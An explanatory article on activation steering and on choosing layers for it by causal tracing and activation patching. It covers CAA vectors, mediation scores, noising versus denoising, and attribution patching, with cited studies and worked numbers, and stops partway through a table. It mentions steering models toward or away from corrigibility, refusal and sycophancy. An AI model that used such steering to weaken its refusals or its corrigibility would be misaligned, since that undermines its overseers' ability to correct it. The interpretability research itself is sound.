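# Choosing Which Layers to Steer with Causal Tracing, and Whether the Relevant Layers Stay the Same

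## What are layers, steering vectors and causal mediation?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state partway through its computation. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Steering can, for example, make the model agree with the user more or refuse less. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a form of model adaptation alongside fine-tuning and prompting, with the advantage that a user can switch it off at any moment.

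A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and a steering vector has to be added at one or more of them. Some researchers choose the layers using activation patching. They copy internal values from one run of the model into another, one layer at a time, and measure how much the output changes. Causal tracing is the version of this experiment that first corrupts part of the input with noise. The researchers then rank the layers by how much a behaviour depends on them. Steering at the highest-ranked layers relies on several assumptions.

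### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they write into it.

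Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens: a head takes something from the stream of one token and writes it into the stream of another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each token's stream separately. Write h(ℓ) for one token's stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for what the attention part and the MLP contribute. The update is

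h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives it, leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation). It follows that the final stream is the embedding plus everything the attention parts and MLPs wrote on the way up, a sum that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out term by term. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the last token's final stream by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. Each product is a logit, a raw score for one candidate next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

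Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so anything added stays there until a later layer cancels it. A vector inserted at layer 10 therefore affects the output in two ways. It carries through to the final sum and shifts the logits directly, and it also changes the input to every later layer, which may change what those layers compute. A vector inserted after the last layer can only shift the logits directly.

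### Steering vectors and the choices they leave open

A steering vector is a direction v that the practitioner adds to the stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation (the internal vector) at the chosen layer and token, h′ is the vector that replaces it, and α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

One standard recipe for v is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. A question about corrigibility, for example, proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, and asks whether it consents. Each question goes through the model twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the other letter, and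 the researchers save the activation at that letter. The vector for layer ℓ is the average difference over all N questions:

v(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ [ activation(ℓ) with the matching answer − activation(ℓ) with the opposite answer ]

The two copies of a question are identical except for the final letter, so topic and wording cancel out, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector at layer 13 with α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and α = −1 lowered it to 0.45. In the same test for sycophancy, the probability hardly changed (0.63 without steering, 0.60 with α = 1), so a vector made this way doesn't always work.

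The formula also gives a different vector at every layer and doesn't indicate which to use, though the choice matters. When Panickssery and colleagues added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, it still worked, and its effect was even larger at some earlier layers, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They guess that the model has already used the relevant information by this depth, so changing it comes too late.

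Steering methods also differ in the token positions where they add the vector. CAA adds it at every token after the user's prompt. An older method, Activation Addition, adds it at the start of the input, and other experiments steer only the last token. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that adding the vector at fewer, better-targeted tokens would allow it to be stronger before the text deteriorates, though they did not test this.

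Steering strength, α, is the most sensitive setting, and its useful range can be narrow. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards sycophancy and had a second model grade the replies from 1 to 10. On arithmetic questions with a mean-difference vector, α = 1 raised sycophancy from about 1 to 9.42 but cut coherence to 4.17, from 9.21 at α = 0.5. At α = 2, coherence fell to the minimum score of 1.

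The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the layer, because the length of the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially with depth. A steering vector of fixed length can therefore be large relative to the residual stream at layer 5 and small at layer 25. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the best layer at one fixed multiplier could have skewed their result. Bajwa and Poesio rescale every vector so that α = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average activation with it, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tries a range of strengths at each of nine candidate layers before choosing one. Even with layer and strength fixed, the outcome varies by prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) highlights one limitation of CAA, which is that it adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present.

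### Mediation: through which part does the effect run?

Patching experiments use the logic of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In the standard example, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also acts on the disease, so it is a mediator, a variable that the cause changes and that then changes the outcome. A trial comparing patients on and off the drug measures the total effect, which includes both routes. The indirect effect is the part that runs through the aspirin.

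Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this to language models, with the prompt as the drug and internal components as the aspirin. In their worked example, the model continues the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" with a probability of 3.1% and "she" with 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

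That number describes the whole model. A total effect depends only on the input, so it doesn't identify which components are responsible (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, 2024). To find the indirect effect through one component, the experimenter leaves "nurse" in the prompt and sets that component alone to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". If the ratio jumps, the component carries gender information that the output depends on. The experimenter can run the same model with and without the change, whereas nobody running a clinical trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

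*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applies the definitions to whole layers, using plain differences in probability. Let x be the original prompt, x′ the altered one and P the probability of the answer of interest:

- total effect = P(x′) − P(x)
- indirect effect through layer ℓ = P(x, with layer ℓ's activation taken from x′) − P(x)
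- direct effect = P(x′, with layer ℓ's activation taken from x) − P(x)

The indirect effect divided by the total effect is the share of the output change that this one replacement reproduces, and we can rank the layers by that share. The shares need not add up to 1, because layers work in sequence on the same stream, so the same information can pass through many of them and count each time.

The ranking also depends on what counts as the mediator. If the experimenter replaces the stream after layer ℓ at every token, the replacement reproduces the whole effect at any depth, because the later layers take their input only from the stream. All layers then rank equally. Differences between layers appear only when the replacement is narrower, such as the stream at a single token or the part that one layer adds. Vig and colleagues found that, for the same bias, the layers that mattered also differed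 between attention heads and neurons. In the smallest standard GPT-2, 10 of the 144 attention heads together matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. When they intervened on individual neurons, the strongest effects came from the embeddings and the first layer.

### Probes and interventions

Probing is another way to look for a behaviour inside a model, and it takes less compute than causal tracing. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations at one layer. High accuracy means the information is present at that layer in readable form, but not that the model uses it.

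Because the stream is additive, information written at layer 4 may still be present at layer 30, where a probe can detect it even though no later layer uses it. A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with the property being studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming these by changing activations and observing the output.

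Probe accuracy can reveal little about where interventions will have the most effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activation reached perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Its accuracy therefore could not be used to rank the layers, even though interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

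Bajwa and Poesio compared the two approaches on three behaviours, choosing one layer for detection by probe accuracy and a block of five adjacent layers for steering by the measured effect of steering. For deception, the best detection layer (12) fell within the best steering block (11–15). For awareness of high stakes and sycophancy, the best detection layers were 20 and 19, while the best steering block was 6–10 for both. The comparison covers only one model, with 32 layers, but for those two behaviours, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate would have missed the best block by nine or ten layers.

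The mismatch also appears for individual features and individual questions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. In a study of medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), the probe's confidence on a given question did not correlate with how much steering changed the answer (r = −0.002).

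### From mediation to steering: three claims

Patching is appealing as a guide to steering because it is an intervention, and so avoids the main objection to probes. Researchers can use it to find the layers that mediate a behaviour, then add the vector only there. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, did this with three small open models. The study used 100 pairs of prompts, such as a message about getting into a PhD programme and a neutral one about receiving an email from it. For each pair, Venkatesh patched every layer in turn and noted which had the largest effect on the model's leaning towards words like "congratulations". Venkatesh then steered at the median of those layers. Adding a mean-difference vector from that layer at the last token of 50 unrelated neutral prompts, with α = 10, shifted the output in the positive direction for between 92% and 100% of them.

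This procedure succeeds for good news, but such a procedure is sound in general only if the ranking is well measured, is stable, and predicts where steering works.

A well-measured ranking would stay much the same under another reasonable way of altering the prompt or scoring the output. Venkatesh repeated the scoring with two other word lists, and the correlations between the resulting orderings of prompts ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. That is moderate to good agreement on the ranking of prompts, but it doesn't show whether the same layers would have ranked highest.

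A layer ranking is stable if it also holds for prompts, behaviours and models other than those used to produce it. The valence study gives some reason for caution about this. The top layers were at 53–66% of the models' depth for good news and 14–27% for bad news, even though the two behaviours look like opposite ends of one scale. The top layer also varied widely among the good-news prompts, which a median doesn't show.

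Practitioners most need patching to predict where steering will work, but mediation does not guarantee that it will. Patching replaces an activation with one the model produced for a closely matched prompt, whereas steering adds one fixed direction to activations from prompts of any kind. A layer might score highly in patching because it routes information onward, as Venkatesh notes, without holding the concept in a form that a single added vector can change. The bad-news results support this. Patching localised bad news more sharply than good news, yet the bad-news vector from the indicated layer had a weak effect in two of the models and a strong effect in the opposite direction in the third. The experiment did not steer at other layers for comparison, so even the good-news result does not show whether patching found the best layer or only an adequate one.

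Other work is more encouraging. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), steering worked in the same regions that causal tests had identified as relevant. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how models guess the meaning of drug names from their affixes. It reports that directions learned at layers 8 and 10 steered the answers smoothly both ways, while one from layer 23, where causal effects were weak, had much less influence. That comparison distinguishes good layers from a poor one, which is easier than picking the best of several plausible layers.

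There is no settled standard for whether steering works. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's strongest steering for high stakes moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript by more than the full gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples. Under the same steering, the model's replies barely changed, from 1.67 to 2.38 on the ten-point scale. A layer ranking could predict the effect on judgements well but the effect on replies badly.

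Each of the three claims can also fail on its own, with different consequences. If steering works about equally well across a broad band of middle layers, a noisy or unstable ranking does little harm, because most of the layers it wrongly picks are still in the band. If the top-ranked layer only passes information along, measuring it more carefully will not help.

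## How do causal tracing and activation patching rank layers?

Researchers rank layers by comparing three runs of the same model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands, and the experimenter saves the activations at every layer and token. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
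2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that make up "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the patched run, the noised prompt goes through the model again, but at one chosen layer and token the experimenter overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this partly repaired state.

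If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information that the noise had destroyed and that the later layers could still use. The tracing effect expresses the recovery as a share of what the noise took away:

tracing effect = [P(patched) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

Suppose restoring one activation raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5 (an invented value). The tracing effect is then (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54. In mediation analysis, the numerator is called the indirect effect through that activation and the denominator is called the total effect, both measured from the corrupted prompt.

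Dividing by the total effect makes prompts comparable. A prompt whose answer starts with a probability of only 0.30 can't gain as much as the Space Needle prompt, but a patch can still restore half of what it lost. The division exaggerates small effects when the corruption barely lowers the probability. If the probability falls only from 0.30 to 0.28, a patch that raises it by 0.01 scores 0.5. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoid this by keeping only examples in which the altered prompt changes the model's top answer. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if the patch makes the right answer even less likely. Curth and colleagues set negative scores to zero, which hides any layer that makes the right answer less likely.

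Causal tracing corrupts the prompt with noise, but many experimenters swap words instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", which changes the right answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The score is then usually the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", put through the same formula. Which layers rank highest can depend on whether the experimenter uses noise or swapped words, and on whether the score uses probabilities or logits.

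The choice of prompts also determines what the experiment can find, because patching only detects what differs between them. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the activations that process the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that process the language. Finding where to steer refusal therefore requires pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model refuses and, as far as possible, in nothing else.

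### The original experiment

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and added noise to the subject of each one, using ten draws of noise per prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. On average, it cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

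They then restored activations at each layer and token. They reported the plain gain in probability without dividing by the total effect, but the division is easy to add:

| What they restored | Token | Layer with the largest average effect | Gain (percentage points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 | 35% |
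| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | 32 (centre) | 8.0 | 43% |

The new finding was that effects were also concentrated in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, several words before the end of the prompt. Strong effects at the prompt's last token were expected, because it comes shortly before the prediction. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at the subject's last token, where restoring attention outputs gained only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then edited facts by changing the weights of a middle MLP, although whether tracing picks the right layer for such edits is a separate question.

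Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention part had almost no effect, which suggested that the model builds up the relevant information over many layers. Meng and colleagues therefore used the ten-layer windows in the table. They restored ten neighbouring layers together, from four below the centre to five above it, and assigned the result to the centre layer. The peak "at layer 17" is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

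Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together gives sharper peaks than restoring the layers one by one and adding up the results. Layers that depend on each other show their effect only when they are restored together. But windows also lower the resolution. Neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, so the scores for layers 17 and 18 come from almost the same intervention. A peak at layer 17 is therefore a good reason to steer somewhere in that region, but hardly any reason to prefer 17 to 15 or 20. Hase and colleagues used windows of five layers, which blur the ranking less.

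### From a grid to one number per layer

Tracing yields a grid with one row per token and one column per layer, and a ranking needs a single number per layer. There are several ways to get it, and they can produce opposite rankings from the same data. The values below are invented, but they follow the pattern that residual-stream patching typically gives:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
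| Last token of the subject | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A token in between | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

At the last token of the subject, layer 5 ranks first and layer 25 last. At the last token of the prompt, the order reverses. When layers are ranked by their maximum over tokens, layer 25 is first, layer 5 second and layer 15 last.

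Hase and colleagues take the maximum across tokens. This method doesn't require knowing beforehand where in the prompt the information sits, but it discards the position. In the invented grid, layer 5's score of 0.75 comes entirely from the subject token, so it is of little use to someone who plans to add a steering vector only at the end of the prompt. The largest of many noisy values also tends to be too high, and this error grows with the number of tokens.

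Using one fixed token preserves information about position, but it can miss the effect entirely. The last token of the subject was decisive in most of the examples Meng and colleagues examined. But for a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the information came in at "Windows", and the last token of the name mattered little.

An effect can also be too spread out to show up when only one token is patched. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched attention and MLP outputs at individual tokens, then at all 34 prompt tokens at once. Layer 18's attention output had no visible effect at any single token but was a major contributor when all tokens were patched together, presumably because many small contributions added up. A cluster of middle-layer MLPs also showed up only when all tokens were patched. Since CAA adds its vector at many tokens,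 an all-token ranking is arguably a closer match to it, as long as the experimenter patches the output of a layer's attention or MLP and not the residual stream.

The last step is to average over prompts, which removes noise but also hides how much prompts differ. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs at the single location that worked best across all prompts, the average probability of the right answer rose to 15.0%. When they chose the best location for each prompt separately, it rose to 23.6%, close to the clean value of 27.0%. Some of the gap between 15.0% and 23.6% arises because picking the highest value for each prompt picks up chance variation, but some probably reflects real differences in where prompts peak.

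Summarising results across prompts can single out a layer that matters for none of them. If half the prompts peak at layer 10 and the other half at layer 20, the median peak, which Venkatesh used to choose where to steer, is layer 15. Averaging can also hide a layer's effect, because a layer that raises the answer's probability on some prompts and lowers it on others can average out to zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, avoid this cancellation in their estimates by averaging absolute values. That ranks layers by how much they matter, but no longer separates a layer that promotes the behaviour from one that suppresses it.

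### Which activation to restore

The experimenter can restore the residual stream at a token, the output of an MLP, the output of an attention part, a single attention head or even a single neuron. In every case the patch amounts to adding a vector to the residual stream. Restoring the stream after layer ℓ adds the difference between the clean and the corrupted stream:

h′ = h(corrupted) + [h(clean) − h(corrupted)]

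Restoring an MLP output likewise adds m(clean) − m(corrupted). This has the form of the steering equation with α = 1, which is the best reason to expect tracing results to be useful for steering.

The residual stream is a running total, so restoring it at layer 15 brings back the contributions of all layers up to 15 at that token. A high score there shows that the information is present at layer 15 and that later layers can turn it into the answer, but not that layer 15 itself added the information.

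Meng and colleagues tested how much the effect of a restored state depends on the MLPs in later layers. They restored the residual stream at one layer but froze the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values, so the MLPs could not respond to the restored state. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states had worked by giving the middle MLPs the right input, whereas the higher-layer states already included the output of those MLPs.

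Restoring only an MLP or attention output comes closer to measuring what one layer adds. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the restored output also reflects everything below that component, because the component computed it from clean input.

Patching a single attention head can show little effect because the rest of the residual stream is still corrupted. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. They traced part of this computation to a head in layer 14 that copies information about the first number to the position of the second. Writing a single head's clean output into a corrupted stream had almost no effect, so they also restored some or all of the stream from layer 13 and compared the result with restoring the stream alone. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend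 starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components later. Patching the residual stream is often enough to choose a layer for steering, since the steering vector is added to the stream anyway.

### Why the highest value can be the wrong one to look for

Restoring the residual stream at every token gives every layer a tracing effect of 1, because the later layers have no other input. Restoring it only at the last token gives layers different effects, but the maximum is still uninformative. The Space Needle prompt ends in "of", which has the same embedding in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring it at the bottom of the model changes nothing and the effect is 0. At the top, the prediction depends only on the last token's stream, so restoring it gives an effect of 1. In between, attention moves information about the subject into that stream. A patch at a higher layer contains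 more of this information and leaves fewer layers that could still read from the corrupted tokens. The effect therefore tends to rise with depth, though not necessarily at every layer.

Anyone who picks the layer with the highest value on this curve will end up at the last layer for every behaviour and every model. That is a poor place to steer, because a vector added there can only shift the logits directly. The informative part is where the curve climbs, which one can measure by subtracting neighbouring values:

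rise at layer ℓ = tracing effect(ℓ) − tracing effect(ℓ−1)

For prompts with three numbers, Hindupur and colleagues restored the last token's residual stream after each of layers 18 to 22 and looked for the largest increase in recovery. Average recovery rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55. They concluded that the model brings the answer to the last token at layer 20, and examined that layer's attention heads next.

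At the token where the two prompts differ, the curve falls instead of rising. Restoring that token's embedding undoes the corruption completely, so the effect starts at 1, and it drops once the information has moved elsewhere. Curth and colleagues use the two curves together. While restoring the changed token works, the other tokens either haven't received its information yet or will still get it directly from that token. Once restoring the last token works, the information has arrived there and no later layer adds anything that contradicts it.

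The effect of patching can move abruptly from an earlier token to the last one. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The prompt mentions John and Mary, then says that John gave the bag to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary is the giver. Restoring the clean activations at the giver's token recovers the right answer in the early layers, and restoring them at the last token does so in the late layers. The switch happens at layers 7 and 8, without passing through any token in between. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar shift in Llama on questions about days of the week. Patching the token that names the day loses its effect somewhere after layers 15 to 17, and the answer appears at the last token from about layer 18.

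These curves make the maximum over tokens especially misleading for the residual stream. If the prompts differ in one token, the maximum is close to 1 in the lowest layers, at the changed token, and in the highest layers, at the last token. A dip in between may only mean that the information is spread over several tokens there. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by restoring MLP outputs instead.

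The layers just above the rise are natural candidates for steering at the last token. The stream there normally holds the relevant information, and later layers can still respond to it. Patching can only suggest that steering will work at these layers, so a steering experiment is needed to confirm it.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Causal tracing repairs one activation in a damaged run. The experimenter can also do the opposite and damage one activation in a healthy run, by copying it from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call the repair denoising and the damage noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The corresponding score for noising is

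noising effect = [P(clean) − P(clean, with one corrupted activation)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

The two scores would be equal if every layer contributed a fixed amount independently of the others. They differ when layers can substitute for each other or depend on each other. Suppose the MLPs of layers 12 and 18 each retrieve the location of the Space Needle independently, and either is enough to give "Seattle" a high probability. Let that probability be 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run. Restoring the output of layer 12 in the corrupted run brings the probability back to 0.9, a denoising effect of 1. Corrupting the same output in the clean run leaves the probability at 0.9 because layer 18 still supplies the answer, so the noising effect is 0. The same holds for layer 18.

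If the model instead needs both contributions, the results switch:

| | Restore layer 12 in the corrupted run | Corrupt layer 12 in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | 0.1 → 0.9 (effect 1) | 0.9 → 0.9 (effect 0) |
| Both layers are needed | 0.1 → 0.1 (effect 0) | 0.9 → 0.1 (effect 1) |

A denoising experiment would rank two redundant layers at the top, while a noising experiment would rank them at the bottom. Both rankings are correct, because each layer can produce the answer and the model can do without it while the other is intact.

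Layers that work in sequence complicate this further, because denoising can favour the later ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are all necessary, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas restoring the neuron works because its saved value already reflects the earlier steps.

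In real models, unlike in these examples, backup tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up for about 70% of the contribution of a part that researchers had knocked out. Noising that part would show only about 30% of its real effect, so a layer without any backup could rank above it.

The difference between denoising and noising matters for steering because practitioners sometimes want to produce a behaviour and sometimes to remove one. Producing a behaviour is closer to denoising, because the vector added at one layer has to be sufficient while the rest of the model runs as before. Removing a behaviour can fail when layers are redundant. If a practitioner subtracts the relevant direction at layer 12, layer 18 may write it back into the residual stream. Practitioners can spot this risk from a noising score near zero at layer 12, but not from a high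 denoising score there.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching takes one model run for each site tested. A full grid of layers and tokens for GPT-2 XL and a ten-token prompt has 480 cells, so testing 1,000 such prompts with ten draws of noise each would take 4.8 million runs. Testing individual neurons instead of layers would take far more runs per prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

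Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed as a shortcut, estimates all the effects at once. Let M(a) be the output score, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation a in the corrupted run, with everything below and beside it left as it is. Let δ be the change that a patch would make, a(clean) − a(corrupted). Exact patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a known point, gives

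M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇M(a) contains, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes. H contains the second derivatives, which describe how those rates themselves change along the way. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = ∇M(a(corrupted)) · [a(clean) − a(corrupted)]

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate until the activation reaches its clean value. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the clean values exceed the corrupted ones by 3 and 1, and the gradient is 0.2 for the first and −0.1 for the second. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by 2 in their logit difference, the estimated tracing effect is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. For a noising estimate, the experimenter takes the gradient in the clean run and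 subtracts the clean activation from the corrupted one, as Kramár and colleagues do.

Attribution patching takes less compute because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation at every layer and token. Two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, supply the activations, and the rest is multiplication and addition. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Using activation patching to test each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at every token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, about 30,000 times as much compute.

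Attribution patching has a much smaller advantage for ranking whole layers. Exact patching of the residual stream at one fixed token of GPT-2 XL takes 48 patched runs per pair of prompts, only about twelve times the compute of the estimate. The estimate is also least accurate here. Nanda found it decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a residual stream. This is probably because attribution patching leaves out the formula's second term, which quadruples when the change δ doubles, while the first term only doubles. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that this missing term depends on how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so one can't determine its size from the patched component alone. Exact patching is usually feasible for ranking a few dozen layers, and is the better choice when it is.

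When measuring every site exactly would take too much compute, estimates and exact patching work well together. Kramár and colleagues rank all sites by their estimated effects and then check the top of the list with exact patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead uses some of the exact measurements on a representative sample, then shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact measurements to check the largest estimates.

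But a smaller error does not always mean a better ranking. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves their order unchanged, so this correction only helps compare them with components that were measured exactly. Zhang and colleagues' proposed version for large sets of prompts can change the order of the estimates, because it fits a separate correction for each component using a few fully measured prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, it cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%.

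## How much does the ranking depend on how it is measured?

Meng and colleagues found that the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL have large effects on factual recall, but this peak in the middle layers largely disappears when the experimenter corrupts the prompt by swapping words instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, where the subjects in each pair have the same number of tokens. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects there was hardly any peak, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

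A lower peak doesn't change the ranking if every score shrinks by the same factor, but measurement errors can then change the order more easily. Suppose the true scores are 0.30 for layer 16 and 0.20 for layer 20, and each measurement can be off by up to 0.03. Errors of that size can't reverse the order, but they could if the true scores were a third as large, at about 0.10 and 0.07.

The first three layers also had large effects. Zhang and Nanda disregard these because the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. Someone who ranks layers by score alone would therefore put these early layers near the top, even though they have no special connection to the behaviour.

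### Why noise and swapped words give different results

Part of the difference may be harmless. After a swap from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, the subject is still a famous building and the answer is still a city. Noise destroys even this shared information, so layers that process it can also get a high score.

Zhang and Nanda suspect a more serious problem, that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because a noised embedding matches no word and so gives the layers input unlike anything in training. They looked for signs of this in GPT-2 Small on 500 John-and-Mary prompts. In a normal run, attention heads called name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name and copy that name to the output. After a swap, they do the same with the other name. After noise, they give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other.

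Restoring activations also works less well after noise than after a swap. Restoring the heads that control the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). A site can therefore score low under noise because the rest of the run is too disrupted for the restored activation to have its usual effect. Under noise, one first-layer head that normally helps with this task appeared to harm it.

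Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak, since swapping words gave more concentrated effects on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever a suitable replacement exists and using noise otherwise.

The results also depend on which words are swapped. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed only the second mention of the giver's name, but they found all three with almost every variant of the method when they replaced the first mentions of both names with random names.

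The layer at which information reaches the last token may depend less on the type of corruption. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) locates this handoff in three vision-language models that judge whether an image is unsafe. The handoff came at layers 44, 18 and 26 with pairs of images that differ only in a small edited region, and at layers 45, 19 and 24 with noise on the image tokens. This comparison covers only runs in which noise changed the verdict, so it may overstate the agreement. Still, the position of a sudden rise should be more robust than the height of a broad peak.

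### Probability, log probability and logit difference

Three common scores are the probability of the right answer, the logarithm of that probability, and the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one. Under softmax, this difference equals ln[P(right) / P(wrong)], so these two probabilities are enough to compute all three scores.

Suppose that on each of two prompts the right answer has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.01 in the corrupted run, and that the wrong answer has 0.01 and 0.60. Patching three different layers gives these invented results:

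| | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
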